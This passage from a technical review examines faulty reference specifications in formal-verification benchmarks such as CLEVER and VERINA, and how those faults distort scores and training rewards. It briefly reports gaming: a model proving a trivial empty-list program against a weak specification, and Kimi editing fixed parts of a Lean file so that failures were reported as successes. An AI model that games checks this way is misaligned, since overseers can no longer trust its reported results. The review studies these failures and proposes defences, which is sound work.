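None of these counts depends on whether the specification matches the description. CLEVER scores 97.6, and its only listed defect is its share of near-duplicates, yet Sosso and colleagues found that about half of its references are faulty. FVAPPS scores even higher, although Bursuc and colleagues consider its specifications weaker than the others. A score above 95 for HumanEval in Dafny or Verus is therefore very weak evidence of how many of its references are right.

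Placeholders are defects because a specification that relies on an invented default value can't express the intended task. They appear in 36 of the 677 APPS tasks in Dafny (5%) and 10 of the 161 HumanEval tasks in Verus (6%). These are minimum counts of defective entries, since an entry without placeholders can still be wrong in other ways.

### An APPS reference with a wrong formula

Bursuc and colleagues print one of the APPS-derived Dafny tasks, DA0043, to illustrate near-duplicates. They don't comment on its correctness, but its reference contains a mistake that none of their counts would detect. The program must return how many integers from a to b are divisible by k. The precondition requires only that k is positive and a is at most b, so a and b may be negative.

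The reference computes the answer as FloorDiv(b, k) − FloorDiv(a − 1, k), where FloorDiv should divide and round down. This formula would be right, but the definition of FloorDiv isn't. In simplified form, it reads:

```dafny
function FloorDiv(a: int, b: int): int
{ if a >= 0 then a / b else (a - b + 1) / b }
```

The adjustment for negative numbers is needed in languages such as C, where division rounds toward zero. Dafny's division already rounds down when the divisor is positive, so the adjustment often makes the result too small.

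When k = 3, a = −1 and b = 0, the only multiple of 3 in the range from a to b is 0, so the correct answer is 1. FloorDiv(0, 3) is correctly 0. But FloorDiv(−2, 3) is (−2 − 3 + 1)/3 = −4/3, which Dafny rounds down to −2, while the correct value is −1. The reference therefore requires 0 − (−2) = 2 and rejects the correct answer.

A language model wrote this specification from a Python problem. Python's integer division rounds down too, so the model probably introduced the mistake when it wrote the Dafny version. The mistake doesn't affect ranges of positive numbers, which a reviewer would be most likely to try.

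In the same reference, FloorDiv and the function that counts the multiples are ordinary Dafny functions, so a program can satisfy the reference by calling the counting function. Thakur and colleagues designed CLEVER's specifications to prevent this kind of copying. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent it in other entries by making such functions available only to the verifier.

### Defects from the source and defects from translation

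Bursuc and colleagues also inspected specifications by hand. For each language and source, they randomly chose five tasks that a model had solved and looked at the solutions. With eight sources each in Dafny and Verus and nine in Lean, the sample contained at most 125 solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations.

The defects differ by language. In Dafny, the inspection found no problem with the models' behaviour, although some solutions were trivial because the specification was weak. In Verus, translation weakened many specifications. In Lean, some weak specifications came from the original sources.

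One Verus specification inherited a defect from a Lean task based on the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing. The program must compute the convolution of two lists, an operation that multiplies and adds their elements, but the Lean specification fixes only the length of the result. A model translated it faithfully into Verus, so the Verus version is just as weak. According to an appendix, people checked the NumPy specifications by hand, but some errors "have slipped past".

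Another inherited defect is in CLEVER's reference specification for the distinct elements of a list. In the vericoding experiments, a model exploited it by writing a program that always returns the empty list and proving that program correct.

The Verus version of an APPS task, VA0209, shows how translation can make an existing defect worse. The precondition in the Dafny source requires the input to describe a grid with at least three rows and three columns, in which certain cells contain 0. It uses functions that split text into lines and turn text into numbers, but the specification doesn't define those functions.

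The original author left some functions undefined, and the translating model filled them in with placeholders. In the Verus version, the function that splits the input into lines always returns the single line "dummy". The model also replaced the precondition with `true`, which permits every input.

Verus also allows some faults that Dafny doesn't, because Verus programs use machine integers. For example, a translation of HumanEval problem 53 might declare two 32-bit integers and require the program to return their exact sum as a 32-bit integer. If the specification doesn't limit the inputs, it is unsatisfiable, because 2,000,000,000 + 2,000,000,000 is too large for the output type. This fault wouldn't show up in the count of ghost-type problems, since all the types are valid in running code.

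The percentages from the manual inspection are not error rates for the suite, because Bursuc and colleagues inspected only tasks that a model had solved. This excludes unsatisfiable references and may overrepresent weak ones, which are often easier to satisfy. Five solutions per set are also far too few to compare the sets with each other. Even if all five HumanEval solutions in Verus had sound specifications, an error rate of up to about 45% would still be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level.

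Bursuc and colleagues argue that a weak or badly translated specification still defines a valid task, though not the intended one. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure whether a model can satisfy a formal specification. But a model that solves DA0043 hasn't shown that it can count multiples correctly, because a program that counts them correctly for negative ranges would fail.

### Which sets still need an audit?

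Sosso and colleagues compared every reference in CLEVER with an independently written specification, but none of these studies does so for a Dafny or Verus set. Coverage is best for MBPP-DFY, though Lahiri's tool left 89 of the 153 specifications unchecked. For HumanEval and APPS in Dafny and Verus, the manual evidence covers at most five solved tasks for each combination of source and language, and it covers at most five solved tasks among the 4,006 FVAPPS entries in Lean.

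The results for CLEVER don't carry over to the Dafny and Verus versions of HumanEval, which don't derive from it. An error such as CLEVER's missing pair of parentheses has no reason to appear in them, though they may have mistakes of their own. The Dafny and Verus versions of VERINA are translations of its Lean references, so they probably contain the original faults. The vericoding paper appeared in September 2025, before VERINA's developers made their corrections in January 2026, so users can't assume that the translations include those corrections.

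MBPP-DFY's weak references may also appear in the vericoding suite, which contains 443 Dafny tasks from DafnyBench and 440 translations into each of the other two languages. If tasks 2, 126, 161 and 249 are among them, all three versions of each task probably lack the same requirements.

*VeriEquivBench* (2025), which presents another Dafny benchmark, argues that relying on handwritten references has held back earlier benchmarks and that flaws in those references undermine the benchmarks' validity. It instead scores a specification by comparing it with the model's own code. The argument is a reason to avoid references, but it doesn't establish how many of the existing ones are wrong.

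The studies of MBPP-DFY and the vericoding suite date from 2024 and 2025, so they don't cover corrections made in later releases. They also give no reason to assume that the unchecked references are correct. Most of CLEVER's faults were unknown until researchers examined every entry.

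## How much do faulty references change reported results?

Faulty references change CLEVER's scores a lot and VERINA's much less. On CLEVER, Claude wrote specifications that it judged valid for 158 of 161 entries, but the benchmark accepted only 62. Nobody has measured the effect on the Dafny and Verus sets, because too few of their references have been properly checked.

### Valid and accepted specifications

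Sosso and colleagues scored each generated specification in two ways. A specification is accepted if the agent proves it equivalent to the reference, which is CLEVER's own rule. It is valid if it is accepted, if the agent finds that both specifications are defensible readings, or if the agent finds a fault only in the reference. The table counts an entry if the system succeeded under the simple prompt, the guided prompt or both. The last two columns leave out the 81 entries with a faulty reference or helper function.

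| System | Valid, of 161 | Accepted, of 161 | Valid, of 80 sound entries | Accepted, of 80 sound entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 158 | 62 | 77 | 61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 73 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 63 | 44 |

Claude had a valid specification for all 81 faulty entries, but CLEVER accepted only the one for entry 160, where Claude had used the faulty helper function. The other 80 make up five sixths of the 96-entry gap between the columns. The remaining 16 entries in the gap have sound references.

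Those 16 are mismatches, in which Claude wrote a defensible specification that differs from an equally defensible reference. No proof of equivalence exists for them, so the cause wasn't a lack of time or a failure to find a proof. When Claude also listed several readings of each description, the gap on sound entries fell to 13 (78 valid, 65 accepted).

GPT-5.4's gap of 15 on sound entries is less clear-cut, because in eight of them it marked as faulty a reference that the audit classified as sound. If those eight references are in fact faulty, faulty references explain more of GPT-5.4's gap, but the total stays at 90.

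A model that wrote a correct specification for every entry could get at most 80 of them (50%) accepted. Claude matched 76% of the sound references, though its overall score was only 39%.

The accepted count can also hide differences between systems. Under the guided prompt, Claude and GPT-5.4 each had 56 accepted specifications, but Claude had 157 valid ones and GPT-5.4 140. About half of this difference comes from entries with sound references, so repairing the faulty references would not reveal all of it. The accepted count can also mislead someone trying to improve a prompt. Guidance raised Claude's valid specifications from 147 to 157, while its accepted ones fell from 59 to 56.

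The main weakness of these figures is that each system judged its own specifications. Sosso and colleagues checked Claude's judgements systematically, but not those of the other two. Some wrong specifications also count as valid, such as GPT-5.4's for entry 97, which repeats the reference's mistake.

Wang and colleagues had experts review 100 specifications that had passed tests and language-model judges, and the experts confirmed 90. As a rough estimate, if a tenth of the Claude specifications counted as valid were also wrong, about 142 would remain, still more than twice the number that CLEVER accepted.

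### What happened when researchers corrected the entries

In the preliminary study, the provers also attempted the corrected versions of the 17 faulty CLEVER entries, which allows a direct but small before-and-after comparison. The table shows how many of the 49 entries each prover solved. Numina-Lean-Agent adds search and discussion tools to Claude Code.

| Prover | Solved with the original entries | Solved after the corrections |
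|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 32 of 49 (65%) | 47 of 49 (96%) |
| Claude Code | 31 of 49 (63%) | 40 of 49 (82%) |
| Aristotle | 28 of 49 (57%) | 37 of 49 (76%) |

Numina-Lean-Agent was one problem ahead of Claude Code with the original entries and seven ahead after the corrections. It had already solved all 32 sound entries, so the errors had limited its score.

Some of the corrections change the program instead of the specification, so not all of the improvement comes from better references. Claude Code also wrote the corrections, which may have favoured the two systems built on it. VERINA had only six errors to fix, and each prover solved two to five more entries with the corrections.

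### End-to-end results

In the original tests by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 solved at most one problem end to end, with a limit of 600 seconds for all four tasks together. The best configurations proved three specifications equivalent to their references and 14 programs correct, but the two groups hardly overlapped.

Faulty references can't explain much of that result. At least 78 entries had a sound reference and a feasible programming task, and the models solved only one of them. The limit then was the models' ability to write proofs.

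Faulty references limit scores more as models improve. In the 2026 audit, Claude met CLEVER's end-to-end rule on 55 entries, GPT-5.4 on 56 and Kimi on 35. Claude's total rose to 59 when Sosso and colleagues included its multiple-specification run. All 59 are among the 78 sound and feasible entries, so Claude solved about three quarters of the problems that could be solved honestly, although its official score would be 37%.

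The rise from 1 to 59 also has causes other than better models. The newer agents could search Lean's libraries and had much more time for each attempt, up to an hour for Claude and GPT-5.4 and up to four hours for Kimi. The median proof attempt took 6.7 minutes for Claude and 5.6 minutes for GPT-5.4, and end-to-end success requires two proofs, so many of their successes might not have fit within the original 600-second limit.

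Sosso and colleagues also had each system write a program for its own specification and prove it correct, so the programming task no longer depended on the reference. Four entries remain infeasible because of their fixed parts, which leaves 157. The table gives two counts of the entries on which a system completed such a proof, first those with a valid specification and then those with an accepted one.

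| System | Valid specification and proved program, of 157 | Accepted specification and proved program, of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 151 (96%) | 60 (38%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 142 (90%) | 57 (36%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 (75%) | 38 (24%) |

The programs and proofs in both columns come from the same runs, so the results differ only because of the grading rule. The second column fits CLEVER's rule because a program that meets a specification equivalent to the reference also meets the reference.

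Neither column measures ability exactly. The second excludes many good specifications. The first relies on the system's own judgement of its specification, and if the system overlooked a missing constraint, the program would be easier to prove correct. Lean guarantees that all 151 of Claude's programs meet the specifications Claude wrote, but not that they do what the descriptions require.

### Programs proved correct against faulty references

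Faulty references can also raise a score. In the main programming run, where the agents saw the reference first, Claude proved 104 programs correct, GPT-5.4 105 and Kimi 77. Of these, 34 of Claude's, 33 of GPT-5.4's and 24 of Kimi's were on entries with a faulty reference or helper function. So nearly a third of each system's successes were proved against a specification that doesn't correctly express the task.

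Claude's result of 104 out of 161 (65%) understates Claude's ability to write proofs, since it succeeded on 70 of the 78 sound and feasible entries (90%). But the result overstates how many programs are proven to do what the description asks, because only those 70 proofs use a sound reference. Some of the other 34 programs may well be correct, but their proofs don't establish it.

Pairing a valid specification with one of these programs doesn't solve the problem. With all three prompts included, Claude had both a valid specification and a program proved against the reference on 102 entries, but only 68 of those references were sound. On the other 34, the program was proved against a faulty reference, and nobody has shown that it also meets Claude's valid specification.

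### The effect on VERINA

For VERINA, the comparison by Feng and colleagues of LeetProof's specifications with 188 references had these results:

| Result of the comparison | Problems |
|---|---|
| Equivalent | 150 |
| Fault in the reference | 16 |
| Defensible difference in the precondition | 14 |
| Ambiguous description | 3 |
| LeetProof's postcondition too restrictive | 2 |
| LeetProof's specification incorrect | 3 |

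A benchmark that accepted only equivalent specifications would give LeetProof 150 out of 188, or 80%. Counting the defensible differences and the cases where the reference is at fault raises this to 183, or 97%. (The paper also prints a total of 169 for the same four categories, which seems to leave out the 14 differences in preconditions. Its headline accuracy of 97.4% fits the larger total.)

Only five of the 38 disagreements came from errors by LeetProof, while 16 came from errors in the references. When a system makes fewer mistakes than the references, a disagreement is more likely to come from a fault in the benchmark than in the system. This is already true of LeetProof on VERINA, even though VERINA has far fewer known faults than CLEVER.

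The two ways of scoring differ by 18 percentage points for LeetProof on VERINA and by 60 for Claude on CLEVER. The comparison is only approximate, because the systems differ and the LeetProof team judged its own system's disagreements. But VERINA's developers acknowledged 15 of the 16 reference faults, so the part of LeetProof's gap that comes from those faults has outside support.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

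Researchers who find a faulty reference specification can leave it in, repair it, remove it, or give credit for proving that no program can meet it. Each choice gives the same work a different score.

Gloeckle and colleagues give credit for disproofs on VERINA. Their best result is 74.1%, with Claude Opus 4.5, or 140 of 189 tasks. Twelve of these are proofs that a specification is unsatisfiable. Two other scores can be calculated from the same results:

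| Scoring rule | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count proofs and disproofs | 140 of 189 | 74.1% |
| Count only verified programs | 128 of 189 | 67.7% |
| Leave out the 12 unsatisfiable specifications | 128 of 177 | 72.3% |

Gloeckle and colleagues take the disproofs from the best run of a simpler agent and add them to the results of every method they test. This raises weaker methods' scores proportionally more. For example, GPT-5 paired with Goedel Prover, a model specialized in proofs, scores 40.7%, and disproofs make up 12 of its 77 solved tasks.

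The effect is larger for Harmonic's 96.8% on VERINA, which includes 23 disproofs. Without them, the score is 84.7%. That score still isn't comparable with the 74.1%, because Aristotle started from finished programs, while the models in WybeCoder had to write their own.

On CLEVER, Gloeckle and colleagues repaired the unsatisfiable specifications and gave no credit for disproofs. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 62.1% of the repaired tasks. This is close to the 64.6% of programs that Claude Opus 4.6 proved correct in the audit, but the audit left the references unchanged and allowed programs in Lean's usual functional style, whereas WybeCoder required imperative programs with loops and changing variables. Gloeckle and colleagues warn that their CLEVER results are not directly comparable with those on the original benchmark.

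Scores can change even more for reasons unrelated to faulty references. In one VERINA experiment, GPT-5's score fell from 75.1% to 51.9% when Gloeckle and colleagues began rejecting programs that only wrapped a functional solution in imperative syntax. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an acceptable VERINA specification on the first attempt 42.1% of the time without the test cases in the prompt and 85.1% of the time with them. The tests may have clarified the task or just shown the expected format.

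A score is therefore useful for comparison only if the report also gives the benchmark's release, the number of entries left out or repaired, and separate counts of proofs and disproofs.

### What if the same check is a training reward?

Researchers also use checks like these to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model typically makes several attempts at a problem, a program assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends on a reference specification, a fault in the reference could affect what the model learns as well as its score.

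*Re:Form* (2025) describes a system that trains models to write Dafny specifications for existing code. One of its rewards requires the generated specification to be at least as strong as the reference specification. Dafny's verifier must prove that the generated precondition permits every input the reference permits, and that the generated postcondition implies the reference's. Another reward requires the generated specification to be consistent with the code.

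Suppose the task is to return the largest element of a list, but the reference requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. A correct specification implies this reference, so it earns the reward, although it would fail CLEVER's equivalence rule. But a specification with the same omission earns the same reward, so this check gives the model no reason to add the missing requirement that the result be in the list.

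A reference that requires the wrong answer is worse. If it requires the midrange of a list instead of the median, the correct specification doesn't imply the reference and gets no reward. A specification that requires the midrange does imply it but is inconsistent with code that computes the median, so no specification can earn both rewards.

None of these studies trained a model with CLEVER's equivalence rule as the reward, but the audit's results show which specifications that reward would have favoured. Under the simple and guided prompts, the three systems wrote 966 specifications and judged 824 of them valid. CLEVER accepted 296 of these. The other 528 would have received no reward, and 432 of those were on faulty entries.

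Only five of the 296 accepted specifications were on faulty entries, so for these systems the rule would mostly have withheld deserved rewards and rarely have rewarded a mistake.

Training could make those rare cases more important. If a model writes 16 correct specifications for a faulty entry, all of them get a reward of 0. None is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the entry. If 15 are correct and one repeats the reference's mistake, that one gets a reward of 1 and the average is 1/16. Training then makes the mistake more likely and the correct specifications less likely.

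Wang and colleagues observed a related effect with a reward that gave correct but slow programs half as much as fast ones. Early in training, when the larger of their two models rarely wrote fast programs, slow ones grew to as much as 67.4% of its correct programs. As fast programs became common, the share of slow ones fell to 0.4%. With a faulty reference, the correct specification never earns the higher reward, so the model would have no incentive to unlearn the mistake.

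Thakur and colleagues also suggest collecting generated specifications that a model has proved equivalent to the references and training new models on them. In the audit's runs, fewer than 2% of such specifications came from faulty entries, whereas about half of CLEVER's references are faulty. But the collection would omit nearly all of the faulty entries, and for ambiguous entries it would contain only the author's reading. It would also contain more faulty specifications if the model shared more of the author's mistakes.

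For programming tasks, the main danger is a reference specification that is too weak. A reward for any proved program would favour whichever program is easiest to prove, even a trivial one. Models already write such programs without being trained on this reward. In the vericoding experiments, for example, one program always returns an empty list.

A model may also change the reference. In early runs of the audit, Kimi often edited parts of the Lean file that it was supposed to leave alone. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem or rewrote a fixed specification, and some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then added a check that restores the original text, and a training system would need the same protection.

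Some training methods avoid reference specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) trains a model to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. Half of the maximum reward depends on how many altered behaviours the specification rejects, and is given only if the verifier has confirmed that the specification fits the program. A specification that accurately describes a faulty program would still score well, so the method relies on the programs being correct.

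Wang and colleagues reward specifications that pass executed tests and satisfy language-model judges. With one attempt and no tests in the prompt, their smaller model's success rate on VERINA rose from 2.0% before any training to 73.7% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The larger model's rate rose from 7.2% to 84.5%. So a model can learn to write much better specifications without a reference specification in the reward. But this reward also accepts some faulty specifications. The experts found ten errors in their sample of 100 specifications, all in the precondition, and all ten had passed the tests and the judges.

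These results don't show how much harm faulty references do in training. Measuring that would require training one model with the original references and another with corrected ones, then testing both on problems whose references experts have checked. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

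## How can references be repaired, or scoring made less dependent on them?

Benchmark authors can look for faults before release, change the rule for comparing specifications, make the descriptions less ambiguous, or stop using references, but none of these is enough by itself.

### Checks while writing the reference

A witness is a program with a proof that it meets the reference. CLEVER has complete witnesses for only four entries, but agents can now write most of the others. In the audit by Sosso and colleagues, at least one of the three agents proved a program correct against 109 of the 161 references. Reviewing only the 52 entries on which all three agents failed would have found real defects in 48. Of those, 46 have a faulty reference or helper function, and two (32 and 123) have another defect that makes the task infeasible.

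The other 35 faulty entries have a witness, since the agents wrote their programs after seeing the reference. A program written from the description alone is a stricter check. CLEVER already includes Python and Rust solutions. Translating these into Lean and trying to prove that they satisfy the references would expose a reference that requires the wrong answer, but not one that is too weak.

Authors can test for a weak reference by checking whether it rejects wrong outputs. Many of CLEVER's references are hard to evaluate on a single output, but an author can instead try to prove that the reference accepts a trivial program, such as one that returns the empty list, a constant or its own input. If the proof succeeds and the program is wrong, the reference is too weak. According to the audit's summaries, at least eight of the 80 faulty references (7, 34, 51, 69, 72, 93, 110 and 111) accept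 such a program.

Some mistakes have a recognizable form that an automatic check could flag. If CLEVER had required explicit parentheses wherever a line mixes ∧, ∨, → and ↔, its authors would have had to choose a grouping in the 12 references that lack them. A check could also warn about natural-number operations that lose information and about accessing list elements that may not exist. These three types of mistake occur in 19 of the 80 faulty references. Such a check takes almost no effort to run, but it would also flag correct lines, and an author can still put the parentheses in the wrong place.

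Sosso and colleagues recommend combining property-based testing with an AI reviewer while the reference is being written. They expect this to catch the kind of Lean mistakes found in 48 references, but they didn't try it during writing. Property-based testing alone found few of CLEVER's faults. Feng and colleagues check LeetProof's own specifications in a similar way. A draft must type-check, a language model reviews it, and the testing tool then tries about ten test cases. If a draft fails, the model revises it. The test cases also let a person see what the specification allows without reading Lean.

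The audit's own method has a better record on CLEVER. It compares each reference with a specification that an agent wrote without seeing the reference. In two runs, GPT-5.4 flagged 72 of the 81 faulty entries this way, but it also flagged eight that are classed as sound in the final audit. With Claude, one pass over CLEVER costs about $400, mostly for the proofs. The author still has to decide which specification is right whenever the two differ.

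### Changing the equivalence theorem

CLEVER's theorem treats any two unsatisfiable specifications as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. One is to compare the specifications input by input:

> For every program f and every input x, R(f, x) holds if and only if G(f, x) holds.

The other option is to keep CLEVER's theorem but require a witness showing that both specifications can be met. A program that meets the reference R is enough, because it also meets G if the two specifications are equivalent. The benchmark's authors could therefore supply a witness for each reference once, and models would have nothing extra to prove.

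The next table compares the rules on the earlier toy problem of returning the largest element of a list. S is the correct specification, R1 requires only an upper bound, and R2 wrongly requires the list to be non-empty. U requires the result for the list [7] to be both 7 and 8. The last row uses a repaired version of entry 23, which defines the length of a string recursively.

| Reference | Generated specification | CLEVER's theorem | Input by input | CLEVER's theorem with a witness |
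|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 (unsatisfiable) | U (unrelated, unsatisfiable) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| R2 | A copy of R2 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| R1 (too weak) | A copy of R1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| R2 | S (correct) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| R1 | S (correct) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Recursive length (correct) | `result = string.length` (correct) | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

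Comparing input by input has the same disadvantage in the last row as in the earlier absolute-value example. A program that returns 8 for "abc" and 7 for "bc" satisfies the recursive condition at "abc", but not `result = string.length`. Requiring a witness suits CLEVER better, since some of its references are recursive.

The input-by-input theorem and the witness rule accept only specifications that CLEVER already accepts, so neither can help a correct specification that fails because the reference is wrong. If two specifications agree at every input, the same programs meet both, so the input-by-input theorem implies CLEVER's. The witness rule only adds a condition to CLEVER's theorem. In the audit's runs, requiring a witness would have removed four false acceptances, on entries 67 and 160. It would not have changed the result for any of the more than 500 specifications that the agents judged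 valid but CLEVER did not accept.

### Agreeing on what the description means

Many disagreements concern inputs that the description excludes or doesn't mention. A benchmark could publish a condition P for valid inputs and compare the specifications only where P holds, by replacing R(f, x) with P(x) → R(f, x) and doing the same for G.

In the toy problem, P would require the list to be non-empty. A reference that requires 0 for the empty list would then be equivalent to S, because the empty list would be excluded. R2 would also be equivalent to S, because every valid input already meets its mistaken requirement. Unlike the changes to the theorem, this method can let a correct specification pass despite a faulty reference. It should work for entry 49 if P requires a positive modulus, and for entry 152 if P requires lists of equal length. The audit didn't try this, and the method depends on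 P being right. If P wrongly excluded one-element lists, the comparison would not detect any fault that affects only them. With this method, the benchmark would also no longer test whether a model can work out the precondition.

More precise descriptions would settle other disagreements. Entry 17's description could state that exactly one space separates the notes, and entry 21's that the list contains at least two different numbers. Sosso and colleagues also suggest giving models hints about the formalization, such as a fixed type signature.

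One proposal for finding gaps in a description is to have a language model identify the defensible readings and resolve the differences until only one reading remains. An agent could write a specification for each reading and look for an input on which two specifications differ. The description's author would then choose the intended behaviour, add a sentence to the description and run the agent again.

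In Claude's multiple-specification run, writing up to four specifications for an entry typically cost $0.49. Comparing four specifications in pairs takes six proofs, which would cost about $14 at the average price of an attempt. But an agent can compare only the readings it thinks of. In entry 32, every specification from the three systems required an exact root, so this process would probably have missed the reference's approximate reading.

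A benchmark can also accept several references for one entry. Entry 30, which asks for the positive numbers in a list, could have one reference that fixes their order and another that leaves it free. This works when an entry has few readings, but it is impractical for entry 19, where three independent choices already give eight readings. Each extra reference needs checking, because a faulty one would let wrong specifications pass.

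### A formal way to contest an entry

Even careful authors miss faults in specifications, so it helps if the systems under test can report them. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lets AI agents contest a specification with a machine-checked proof. The benchmark has 2,705 specifications across 43 Lean projects based on real software.

Each specification in Vero is a statement about a variable, `impl`, which stands for a complete set of the programs that the project needs. "No implementation meets this specification" is therefore also a statement that an agent can prove in Lean. Vero accepts three kinds of evidence:

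- **The reference implementation violates the specifications.** The agent proves ¬(S₁(ref) ∧ … ∧ Sₙ(ref)), where `ref` is the implementation supplied with the benchmark. This applies when the agent's task is to prove the supplied programs correct.
- **One specification is unsatisfiable.** The agent proves ¬∃ impl, S(impl).
- **A set of specifications is inconsistent.** The agent proves that each specification in the set can be met by some implementation, but that no implementation meets them all.

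During development, agents found examples of all three. In a project on bitmasks (sequences of bits), three specifications stated that combining two masks preserves the length of the first. The reference implementation cuts the result to the length of the shorter mask, so combining an eight-bit mask with a four-bit one gives four bits. The specifications should have required masks of equal length.

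Three specifications in a key-value store were unsatisfiable because they allowed any comparison function for the keys. One of them stated that a strictly ordered list has no duplicates. If the comparison function returns "less" for every pair, including a key compared with itself, a list with the same key twice counts as strictly ordered. The repair requires the function to return "equal" exactly when the two keys are equal.

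The inconsistent pair concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification required the program to recognize "=" as padding, while the other required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of "9" and "A", which includes "=". Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 proved it in one line after unfolding the definitions.

The agents' evidence led to the repair of 38 specifications in nine of the 43 projects. Mistranslated definitions account for 18 of them and missing conditions for 17. Sixteen of the mistranslations were in a single project, so the 38 mistakes aren't all independent. Ye and colleagues reviewed every case by hand, because a proof of a conflict doesn't show what the author intended. One of the two agents found 33 of the faults and the other found 30, with 25 in common.

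Repairs can be wrong too. Another four specifications for bitmasks compared the number of 1s in a mask with a limit and failed when the count was too large for a 64-bit number. The first repair still failed for masks longer than 2⁶⁴ bits, and the second agent rejected it. After the final repair, Ye and colleagues proved that the reference implementation meets all seven corrected bitmask specifications. This proof is better evidence for the repairs than failing to find another counterexample.

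None of the three kinds of evidence can expose a specification that is merely too weak. Suppose an author leaves a requirement out of a correct specification. Every program that met the original, including the reference implementation, still meets the weaker version, so the first two kinds of proof are impossible. Weakening one specification can't make a consistent set inconsistent either, because any implementation that met the whole set before still does. Even a specification that consists only of `True` can't be contested. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism can't ensure correct or complete specifications, and rely on manual review for that.

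To contest a weak reference, an agent would have to prove that a program meets it and show that the program gives a wrong answer. For entry 34 in CLEVER, the agent could use a program that always returns the empty list. Lean can check the proof and run the program, but someone still has to establish that the answer is wrong.

### Scoring a specification against the model's own code

*VeriEquivBench* avoids handwritten references by comparing a model's specification with the model's own code. Its equivalence score requires that the code meet the specification, which Dafny checks as usual, and that the specification allow no output other than the code's.

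For the second requirement, a script asks Dafny to consider an arbitrary output that satisfies the specification and prove that it equals the program's output. Suppose `Max` returns the larger of two integers, a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. In simplified form, the check is:

```dafny
m := *;                    // any integer
assume m >= a;             // the postcondition
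var answer := Max(a, b);
assert answer == m;
```

If a = 3 and b = 5, the program returns 5, but the postcondition also allows m to be 4. The assertion therefore fails, and the pair doesn't receive the score. The assertion would pass if the postcondition also required the result to be at least b and to equal one of the two inputs.

If the code meets the specification, the second check can succeed only when the specification allows exactly one output for each input. The score therefore rejects correct specifications of tasks with several right answers, as LeetProof's third check does. Dafny may also fail to prove a true equivalence, so a low score doesn't always indicate a weak specification.

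*VeriEquivBench* validates the score on the 50 handwritten MBPP-DFY programs, 14 of which failed. Two of the 14 had implementation errors or ran out of time, and the paper attributes the other 12 failures to missing postconditions. Stronger postconditions fixed eight of the 12. Two others improved but still failed, and the last two remained unresolved.

At least one of the eight fixes doesn't correct a real fault. Task 625 swaps the first and last elements of an array, and the fix requires the array's length to stay the same. But a Dafny array can never change its length, so every program that met the original specification already meets the new requirement. The failure probably comes from how the script represents a modified array. Each of the 14 failures therefore needs review before it is counted as a faulty reference.

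The paper also applies the score to whole collections. The share of entries that pass is 76% for MBPP-DFY, 61% for CloverBench and 43% for DafnyBench, which wasn't designed to have complete specifications. These figures have the same limitation.

Removing the reference allows larger benchmarks. *VeriEquivBench* has 2,389 problems, most adapted from LeetCode. In its tests on newly generated problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent code and specifications, at 2.65% with four attempts per problem. Many of those solutions had simplified code that didn't match the description.

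The main weakness of the score is that it gives full credit to a wrong program if the specification is wrong in the same way. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers, a program that always returns a, with the postcondition `result == a`, gets full credit. The same happens when a model misreads the description and carries the error into both the code and the specification. In one example from the paper, the task is to count the possible brackets for a tournament, and the model's program and specification both give 2ⁿ⁻¹ for n players. With three players the formula gives four, but there are three possible brackets, or six if the left and right sides count as different.

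To catch such cases, *VeriEquivBench* adds a second step. Grok-4 translates the specification back into English, and Claude 4 judges whether the translation matches the original description. For the tournament problem, Claude scored the match 5 out of 100. But the printed explanation is about ski-resort revenues, not tournaments, so the example is poor evidence that Claude recognized the mistake. The paper reports that 83% of Grok-4's translations were successful, but that figure also relies on Claude's judgment.

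The best argument for keeping references is that an independent standard catches mistakes shared by a program and its specification. A correct reference for the tournament problem would reject both the program and the specification, however well they match. VERINA's end-to-end task uses a reference for a related reason, to prevent trivial proofs. But the reference must be independent. On entry 97 in CLEVER, GPT-5.4 made the same mistake as the reference's author and passed.

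On this evidence, the equivalence score is more useful for checking a benchmark than for replacing its references. An author could compare each reference with a trusted program and review the entries that fail.

### Version numbers and re-scoring

Correcting a reference changes the task, so a score needs to be reported with the benchmark's release number. Vero records the exact revision of each of its 43 source projects. The Lean version matters too, because a proof that works in one version may fail in another.

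Authors should also list the changed entries and keep the old releases available, so that results on unchanged entries remain comparable. For CLEVER, the unchanged entries could be the 78 with no known defect in the reference or the fixed parts.

The changed entries need new proofs, because proving a generated specification equivalent to the old reference doesn't establish that it is equivalent to the new one, and a program that met a weak reference may not meet its replacement. Re-scoring the other 83 entries, at two proofs each, would cost about $375 at Claude's average price, and is possible only if the researchers have kept the model's specifications and programs.

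Publishing those files could let future models learn the answers. Sosso and colleagues instead publish a SHA-256 hash of each file, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about the contents. They share the files on request, and recipients can use the hashes to check that the files are unchanged.

Benchmarks that borrow references, as the vericoding suite does, should record which release each reference came from. A correction to the original fixes the borrowed copy only if the borrowing benchmark's maintainers import the new version and redo any translations.
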